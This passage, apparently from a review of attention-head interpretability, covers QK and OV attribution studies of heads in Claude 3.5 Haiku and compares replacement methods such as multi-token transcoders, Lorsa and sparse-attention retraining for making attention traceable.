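They therefore ran QK and OV attributions on other passages, including a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. The OV circuit always copied content from the attended position. The QK circuit matched key-side features for content that the model had marked as relevant with query-side features for being about to produce such content. In the multiple-choice case, the mark was "correct answer".

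The features differed in each case, even though the head seems to behave the same way. For example, the multiple-choice query feature is never active at the same time as the sentiment key feature. The head might have one general behavior, or many specific ones that an analyst describes in similar words.

To investigate this, Luger and colleagues looked at the head's weights. They multiplied the "correct answer" feature's vector by the head's key matrix, $W_K$, did the same for other features, and looked for the features that ended up closest to it. The closest ones were other kinds of relevant content, and they are active in a wider range of text than multiple-choice questions. In the residual stream these features are nearly perpendicular, but $W_K$ maps them close together:

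$$\cos(d_i, d_j) \approx 0, \qquad \cos(W_K d_i,\, W_K d_j) \text{ is high}$$

For example, the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but a key matrix that keeps only the first coordinate maps both to 1. The head therefore gives them the same attention score for any query.

The query side showed the same pattern, but the line-width head did not. When Luger and colleagues repeated the analysis with one of that head's year features, the features with the strongest connections were all about years. The comparison suggests that the answer-selection head treats several kinds of relevant content alike, and that this result isn't an artifact of the analysis.

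The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single behavior, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and their description of the behavior, "content the model has marked as relevant", is loose enough to fit a lot of text. They can say only that nothing so far has contradicted the general pattern. A precise description would let them check every passage in the dataset against it, perhaps using another language model as a grader, and count the failures.

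The explanation of the World War II prompt still holds, because the head did match a "correct answer" feature there. But the name "answer selection" is too narrow, and Kamath and colleagues' attributions on that prompt could not have shown the head's broader role.

### The odd one out

Luger and colleagues understand the fourth head least. The tokens it attends from and to are mostly names of places, with some names of people and teams. One passage counts against the guess that it links related things, such as a team and its players. The head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net.

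They wrote their own sentences to test the opposite idea. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. The 185 sentences about cities from the previous section showed the same pattern.

The researchers call this same-set suppression, because the head lowers the scores of cities that belong to the named country. To measure it, they took query vectors from the phrase "The country X" and key vectors from "The city X is well known". For a country and its own cities, the mean cosine similarity was +0.17 in the residual stream and −0.47 between the head's queries and keys.

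The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. The head attended strongly on some passages that weren't about places at all, and on others that mentioned only places from one region, with no odd one out. In one puzzling case, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

QK attribution helped explain this case. The largest contribution to the score paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country in it. So the head was again connecting something that fit the context to something that didn't, but this time the one that didn't fit was at the query position.

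To test this, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names. The log-odds in the table are $\log \frac{A}{1-A}$ for an attention weight $A$, which is the position's score compared with all its rivals together:

| Name at the query position | Attention to "a" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| **Ivory Coast** | 0.87 | 1.9 |
| **51 other African countries (median)** | 0.27 | −1.0 |
| **Lusaka, the capital of Zambia** | 0.10 | −2.2 |
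| **Zambia** | 0.08 | −2.4 |

Attention was much lower with Zambia and Lusaka than with most other names, as same-set suppression predicts. But most of the fall from 0.87 to 0.08 also occurred with countries unrelated to Zambia. Replacing Ivory Coast with a typical other country lowered the log-odds by 2.9, and changing that country to Zambia lowered them by only another 1.4. Something about "Ivory Coast" that the explanation doesn't cover must have raised the head's attention to "a".

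### How "a" came to carry a Zambian feature

The word "a" is unrelated to Zambia, so an earlier component must have written the Zambian feature at that token. The only earlier token related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. HeadVis can rank all heads by how strongly they attend between two chosen tokens, so the researchers used it to look for a head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso". They found one, and its OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head reads on its key side.

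Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the output of one head becomes part of another head's keys. As with query-side features that one head passes to another, the contribution to the later head's score is proportional to the earlier head's attention weight, here the weight from "a" to "chikumbuso". A full explanation of why "Ivory" attends to "a" therefore also has to explain why "a" attends to "chikumbuso", which requires splitting the earlier head's score too.

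The head's behavior is hard to see in ordinary text partly because it sometimes depends on a feature that an earlier head has put at a position, which a list of tokens wouldn't show. However, Luger and colleagues don't report blocking the earlier head to see whether the later one stops attending to "a", so other components may also have contributed. They think they have found only part of what this head does with places.

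### Examining heads in open models

Other researchers can now look for similar cases. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced that the website Neuronpedia offers HeadVis for more than 36,000 heads across 37 models. Their example is an induction head in Qwen 3.5 0.8B that attends to earlier copies of a beetle's Latin name. They found it by sorting heads by induction score, a method that would be less likely to find the looser matches described above.

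All four studies of Haiku also relied on feature attributions, which require more than the model itself. In the code that Luger and colleagues released, attention patterns and PCA plots require only the model and some text, but splitting an attention score into feature pairs also requires a trained sparse dictionary.

### Contrasting many prompts without a dictionary

The contrastive-covariance method of Lee and colleagues doesn't use the dictionary or rely on one prompt. It takes the average product of queries and keys that match in some property and subtracts the average product of those that don't. Because it averages over thousands of query and key vectors, what it finds can't be a quirk of a single text.

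A simple case shows why the subtraction isolates the property. Suppose the property $z$ is either 1 or −1, and a second property $w$ also affects the vectors:

$$\mathbf{q} = z_q\, u + w_q\, u', \qquad \mathbf{k} = z_k\, v + w_k\, v'$$

When the property matches, $z_q z_k = 1$, and when it doesn't, $z_q z_k = -1$. If $w$ is independent of $z$ and behaves the same way in both sets, its terms cancel or average to zero, which leaves

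$$\Delta C = u v^\top - (-u v^\top) = 2\,u v^\top$$

A singular value decomposition then returns $u$ as the property's direction for queries and $v$ as its direction for keys. Real properties may need several directions, so Lee and colleagues keep enough to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size.

The first tests used small attention models with properties chosen in advance. The method found the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both properties. When it didn't, the model packed the properties into shared directions, and the method got the number wrong. Large models may well do the same, which would make their directions harder to interpret.

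Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick out items of a requested category from a list. They wrote 2,000 prompts and chose the three heads whose attention most favored the right items. One direction was enough for each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries). Swapping the parts of two items' key vectors that lay along these five directions moved much more attention to the wrong item than swapping the parts along five random directions.

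In the experiment on objects in labeled boxes, which used 3,000 prompts with nine objects each, the researchers tested whether the directions apply beyond the prompts they came from. They derived the directions for an object's place in the list from prompts that all asked about the same object, then tested them on questions about other objects. Swapping only these directions still moved some of the attention.

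Lee and colleagues split the scores in one example into place, identity and an unexplained remainder, which is visible at many tokens. They don't report an average share, so it's unclear how much place and identity usually explain. In the same example, the place directions gave some support to one wrong box and the identity directions gave some to another. The final attention weights would largely hide these mistakes.

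These results are better evidence of a general rule than a single QK attribution is, but the objection to naming heads after tasks still applies. The box experiment uses one prompt template and covers only heads that attended to the correct box on at least 30% of the prompts, where chance would be 11% with nine boxes. The method might find directions for "1" and the three-digit endings if it were applied to years in the line-width head, but it would not reveal the head's behaviors for long words and line breaks unless researchers already suspected them.

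The method could still help answer the question that Luger and colleagues left open. One could compute directions for the answer-selection head separately on multiple-choice questions, on sentiment tasks and on dialogues. If the key directions were nearly the same in all three, and swapping the directions from one task moved attention in the others, the head would probably have a single behavior. If the directions differed and the swaps had no effect across tasks, the head would probably have several behaviors.

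## Replacing or retraining attention to make it traceable

A head is too large a unit to explain if it has several unrelated behaviors. It may also be too small, because several heads could share one behavior that none of them shows clearly. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with the way MLPs represent more concepts than they have neurons. Splitting one head's attention score would then explain only part of the shared behavior, and the result would also include whatever else that head is doing at the same position.

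Some researchers have therefore looked for better units than heads. Most of them train a second network, made of smaller and more readable parts, to reproduce what an attention layer does. One group instead retrained the model itself so that its heads attend to very few tokens.

### One behavior in several heads

Suppose head 1 divides its attention equally between a name and the previous token, while head 2 attends only to the previous token. Both heads copy the same information, but head 2 writes it half as strongly and with the opposite sign. Together, they copy the following amounts:

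$$\text{name: } 1 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5, \qquad \text{previous token: } 1 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0$$

Together, the heads copy only from the name, although both attend to the previous token. An analyst who studied either head alone would think the previous token mattered.

Luger and colleagues suspect that real models do something like this, but they wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. They would like to find a behavior that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. The heads that track line width don't qualify, because each one is interpretable on its own. Toy models can produce attention superposition, but it isn't clear that they capture anything that happens in real heads.

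The other evidence is indirect and comes from the networks that researchers have trained to replace attention. These networks differ mainly in where they get the attention pattern:

| Method | What it learns | Source of the attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention-output SAE** | Features in an attention layer's output | The original model |
| **Multi-token transcoder** | Features that move from one position to another | A mixture of the original model's frozen patterns |
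| **Lorsa** | Thousands of narrow attention units | Newly trained QK circuits |
| **Sparse-attention post-training** | A new version of the model | The retrained model |

### Features in the output of attention

An attention-output SAE reads the output of an attention layer after the heads have added their contributions together. A behavior that two heads share can therefore appear as a single feature. If $e$ is the feature's encoder vector, its input at position $q$, apart from a constant bias, is

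$$e^\top \sum_h o_h(q) = \sum_h \sum_{k \le q} A_h(q,k)\, e^\top W_{OV}^h\, x_k$$

Each term is one head's contribution from one position. But the weights $A_h(q,k)$ are already fixed when the SAE reads the output, so the SAE can describe what the heads contributed but not why they attended to those positions.

Jermyn and colleagues found these features less useful as graph nodes than they had expected, and they mention two other drawbacks. Different heads can contribute to the same feature on different prompts, so a feature isn't tied to particular heads. A feature also activates only at the query position, which makes it harder to see what the heads were attending to. These SAEs are fairly convenient to train, though, because they can learn from one token position at a time.

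*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) trains a transcoder for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The transcoder has a separate encoder for each attention head, which makes it easy to tell which head a feature came from. If several heads share a behavior, though, that behavior may appear as several features.

### Mixing the model's own patterns

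In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues described the multi-token transcoder, which learns what information moves and which heads move it at the same time. It has three steps:

1. An encoder computes each feature's activation $z_f(k)$ at the position the information comes from.
2. The feature moves to other positions through its own attention pattern, which is a weighted sum of the original heads' patterns.
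3. A decoder writes the result to the residual stream at the new position.

If $c_{f,h}$ is the weight that feature $f$ gives to head $h$, and $d_f$ is the feature's decoder vector, the output is

$$\hat{o}(q) = \sum_f d_f \sum_{k \le q} \Big(\sum_h c_{f,h}\, A_h(q,k)\Big)\, z_f(k)$$

The weights can be negative. In the example with the name and the previous token, a feature with weights of 1 and −0.5 would attend only to the name, so the shared behavior would appear as one unit.

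Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attends to whatever breaks a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracks negative sentiment that is about to be negated, and its output changes sign once the negation arrives. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly identical weights over the heads.

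To test for attention superposition, the researchers trained another version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Its features also looked worse, and more of them connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

The difference in accuracy is hard to interpret because a network with fewer options would probably fit worse even if each behavior belonged to one head. The messier features are stronger evidence, but the researchers judged them informally.

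Features may also span layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of two layers and compared it with separate SAEs for each layer. The joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features for the same error, which they consider significant evidence that attention representations cross layers. The saving could also arise because both layers read the same residual stream. Information that stays in the stream would appear in both sets of value vectors even if the heads used it in unrelated ways.

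A multi-token transcoder can show which heads a feature uses, and often what kind of token it attends to. It can't show how those heads formed their patterns, because it mixes patterns the original model has already computed.

### Learning the patterns as well

Jermyn and colleagues had first tried a more ambitious approach, an attention replacement layer. They trained a layer with many heads to reproduce the original layer's output, with a penalty on complicated QK and OV circuits. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the researchers ran into training problems they couldn't resolve.

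They then tried to explain attention scores directly with a method they call QK diagonalization. It learns a set of query features and a matching set of key features, and allows each query feature to interact only with its own partner:

$$s(q,k) \approx \sum_i u_i(q)\, v_i(k)$$

Here $u_i(q)$ and $v_i(k)$ are the activations of the $i$-th query and key features. With 100 active features on each side, a score would have at most 100 terms instead of the 10,000 pairs in a QK attribution.

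This simple version did not match the original attention patterns well with a reasonable number of active features. Roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of its performance, and adding more didn't help. Many of the useful features were interpretable, such as one for induction on surnames. The researchers suspected that a single number each for the query and key was too little to represent what a head matches, so they began testing features with several dimensions.

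He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got further by simplifying only the OV circuit. Their method, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), replaces a layer's heads with thousands of units. Each unit reads one direction $w_v$ at the key positions and writes one direction $w_o$ at the query position:

$$z(q) = \sum_{k \le q} A(q,k)\, w_v^\top x_k, \qquad \hat{o}(q) = \sum_{\text{active units}} z(q)\, w_o$$

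Only the units with the largest activations $z(q)$ write anything at a given token. The attention pattern $A$ comes from a new QK circuit that Lorsa learns during training. A separate QK circuit for every unit would take too many parameters, so groups of units share one:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Original heads per layer** | 12 | 32 |
| **Lorsa units per layer** | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
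| **Separate QK circuits per layer** | 96 | 256 |
| **Active units per token** | 64 | 128 |

Lorsa takes eight times as many parameters as the attention layer it replaces.

Lorsa units can respond to specific properties of a number. When Llama 3.1 8B reads "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, and three other units identify 62 in the same way.

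He and colleagues also asked a language model to describe Lorsa units and SAE features in Pythia-160M and then predict their behavior from the descriptions. Across 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six, lower in three and about the same in 15. Lorsa units therefore seem about as interpretable as SAE features. In the conference version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report units that perform induction on characters rather than whole tokens.

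### Do Lorsa units reflect the original heads?

He and colleagues looked for attention superposition by measuring how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributes to each Lorsa unit. They counted the fewest heads that together account for more than 90% of each unit. According to their appendix, about half of the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and a quarter from three or more. Their main text gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25%, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

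By either figure, many units draw on more than one head, but they aren't yet the kind of example Luger and colleagues want. One Lorsa unit performs induction for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two heads, but both are induction heads that an analyst could recognize separately. Lorsa's training also produced these units, so they may not correspond to single behaviors in the model itself.

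Lorsa's learned attention patterns may also differ from the original layer's, because He and colleagues train Lorsa to match the layer's output, not its attention patterns. If two positions hold the same content, a head could give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 while a Lorsa unit gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and the outputs would be identical. Lorsa would reproduce the information correctly, but its attention pattern would misrepresent where that information came from.

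In one test, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the attention output unexplained when it learned its QK circuits from scratch, and 12.4% when it kept the model's original ones. He et al. conclude that the learned circuits capture information that the original ones don't. Learning new circuits may be necessary if a unit combines several heads, but it also means that explaining a Lorsa unit's attention doesn't necessarily explain the model's.

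### Complete replacement models

He and colleagues belong to OpenMOSS, a Fudan University team that has since combined Lorsa units and transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the Neuronpedia website can use one of these replacement models to generate attribution graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. According to the labels on Neuronpedia, the Lorsa sets have about 16,000 units per layer, with 64 active at a time.

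The graphs have separate nodes for transcoder features and Lorsa units. When a user selects a Lorsa node, the site lists the query-side features, key-side features and pairs that contribute most to its attention. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents these lists as explaining why a unit attends from one position to another. They resemble the two lists in Kamath and colleagues' interface, but they are part of the graph, so an analyst doesn't need to find out first which heads carried an edge.

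A complete replacement model could make long explanations easier to follow. The announcement's example is the prompt about the state containing Dallas, where Franco and colleagues' trace in a different model stopped at an MLP. Because a complete replacement model has readable features for the MLPs too, an analyst could start from the features that guide attention and trace back to what activated them.

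However, the lists explain Lorsa's learned QK circuits, not the original heads. The best check would be to steer a listed feature in the original model with attention unfrozen and see whether attention changes as the graph suggests. Neither announcement reports such a test or how accurately the Qwen3-1.7B units reproduce the attention layers. For now, these graphs are probably best used to generate hypotheses.

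### Retraining the model to attend less

Draye and colleagues don't approximate the attention layers at all. In December 2025, they proposed training an existing model further so that its own attention becomes simpler. They add a gate $G(q,k)$ for each head and pair of positions, which is either 0 or 1:

$$G(q,k) \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{k})\big), \qquad o(q) = \sum_{k \le q} G(q,k)\, A(q,k)\, W_{OV}\, x_k$$

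Here $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{k}$ are the head's query and key vectors, and $\sigma$ converts their dot product into the probability that the gate is open. A closed gate blocks a connection completely, which the softmax can't do because it gives every position a nonzero weight.

Training then tries to open as few gates as possible while keeping the model's predictions good enough:

$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\big[|G_\ell|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau$$

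Here, $|G_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$, $\text{CE}$ is the model's cross-entropy loss on next-token prediction, and $\tau$ is the highest loss the researchers will accept. Training automatically adjusts the penalty on open gates to balance the two goals. The penalty increases while the loss is below $\tau$. When the loss rises above $\tau$, the penalty decreases until the loss comes back down.

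| | Original loss | Target loss | Connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2** | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| **OLMo-7B** | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both retrained models ended within 0.01 of their target losses. These targets were slightly above the original losses, although Draye and colleagues say the method retains the original loss. A rise of 0.02 means that GPT-2 gives the correct next token about 2% less probability on (geometric) average, and a rise of 0.04 means about 4% less for OLMo. These reductions are small given that the method removes more than 99.5% of the connections. On a 64-token text, the length the researchers used for GPT-2, an average head keeps fewer than ten connections.

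The results also seem to hold on longer texts. In a preliminary experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a context of 8,192 tokens, about 0.4% of connections remained active. The sparse model found a hidden piece of information 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a version with ordinary attention.

After retraining, attention heads also largely stopped attending to the first token by default. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to this token was close to zero from the sixth layer onward, while it stayed high in the original. This is likely because a head with nothing useful to copy can now close all its gates.

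### Smaller circuits and the antonym graph

Draye and colleagues then tested whether sparse attention makes circuits easier to find. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, they needed 61 heads to account for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer, but only nine in the sparse version. Across all their tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

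They also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs to explain 90% of an average edge's attribution. Each pair is one head attending from one position to another. Training these transcoders for OLMo would have taken too much compute, so it's unclear whether edges become equally simple in larger models.

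In the sparse model's graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carry 80% of the attribution from "large" to "small", each through a single key-query pair. All five pairs connect the token "large" to the last token, and none depends on another. With so few pairs, Draye and colleagues could look at the features behind each one. Features for quoted or bracketed text influenced the queries most, and features for "large" and "opposite" influenced the keys most. The OV circuits then turned information about "large" into "small".

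Draye and colleagues say this agrees with Kamath and colleagues' results, but the agreement is loose. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "opposite" features were on the query side and matched "adjective" features on the key side. In the sparse GPT-2, information about "opposite" seems to have reached the word "large" first and then guided attention from there. This detail is uncertain, because one of the paper's captions describes the "large" and "opposite" features as acting on the query. The two models are also very different, so they might solve the problem in different ways.

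The main drawback of retraining is that it changes the model we want to explain. On two tasks, only about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in the original and sparse versions of GPT-2. Individual connections overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expect these differences, because they want the model to reorganize its computation into something simpler rather than preserve the original circuits.

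A circuit in the sparse GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about the original GPT-2. Retraining makes more sense if people will use the retrained model, since the explanation would then apply to the model they use. Retraining took one week for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo on a single high-end graphics processor, so trying it on models of this size takes a modest amount of compute.

### Comparing the costs

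The replacement networks don't change the original model, but they add reconstruction error. Frozen heads add no error to an attribution graph, while whatever Lorsa units miss presumably goes into more error nodes. The graph then explains more about why heads attended where they did, but may explain less about what information they moved. Kamath and colleagues put SAEs on the residual stream partly to avoid accumulating such errors across layers.

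We can't judge from Lorsa's error of about 11% for one layer how well a model would work with every attention layer replaced. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* shows that reconstruction error can be a poor guide to whole-model performance. In its tests, transcoders had a reconstruction error between those of two kinds of sparsified MLPs. But when the researchers ran whole models with the replacements in place, the transcoder version's predictions were further from the original's than those of any version built from neurons.

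Comparing replacement scores on the same prompts could measure how much attribution graphs lose when attention is replaced. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares these scores for four kinds of transcoders on 100 prompts, and finds that its own design scores 0.04 higher than a per-layer version with the same number of active features. A similar comparison of Qwen3-1.7B graphs with and without Lorsa nodes would show how much influence is lost in attention errors.

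QK circuits remain complicated in all the replacement methods that work reasonably well. He and colleagues shrank Lorsa's query and key vectors in Pythia-160M while keeping the total number of parameters the same. Performance fell sharply once the vectors had fewer than the original 64 dimensions, which fits the difficulties Jermyn and colleagues had with single-number features. He and colleagues suggest that induction may need many dimensions because a head has to match many different previous tokens. An analyst therefore still has to split Lorsa's attention scores into feature pairs, and the lists of pairs are as long as before.

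Luger and colleagues hope that most attention behaviors need only two to six dimensions, a range researchers have some experience interpreting. But some behaviors may need almost as many dimensions as a whole head has. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural size by grouping multi-token transcoder features that used the same heads, and found groups of all sizes rather than a few distinct types.

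Units that write only one direction can also split a general behavior into too many pieces. Lorsa has separate induction units for last names, for abbreviations, for words after "and" or "with", and for Italian text. Each description may be correct, but none of them covers the general behavior of copying whatever followed an earlier match. If the answer-selection head has one broad behavior, Lorsa would probably divide it into many units too, and an analyst would have to work out what they have in common.

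Luger and colleagues suggest trying these methods on a few early-layer heads that researchers already understand. The line-width head would be a good choice, because a successful method should produce separate units for years, long words and line breaks. It should also reproduce the head's odd limit at 1986, since a unit that attended equally for 1987 would be simpler to describe than the original head but would not match its behavior.
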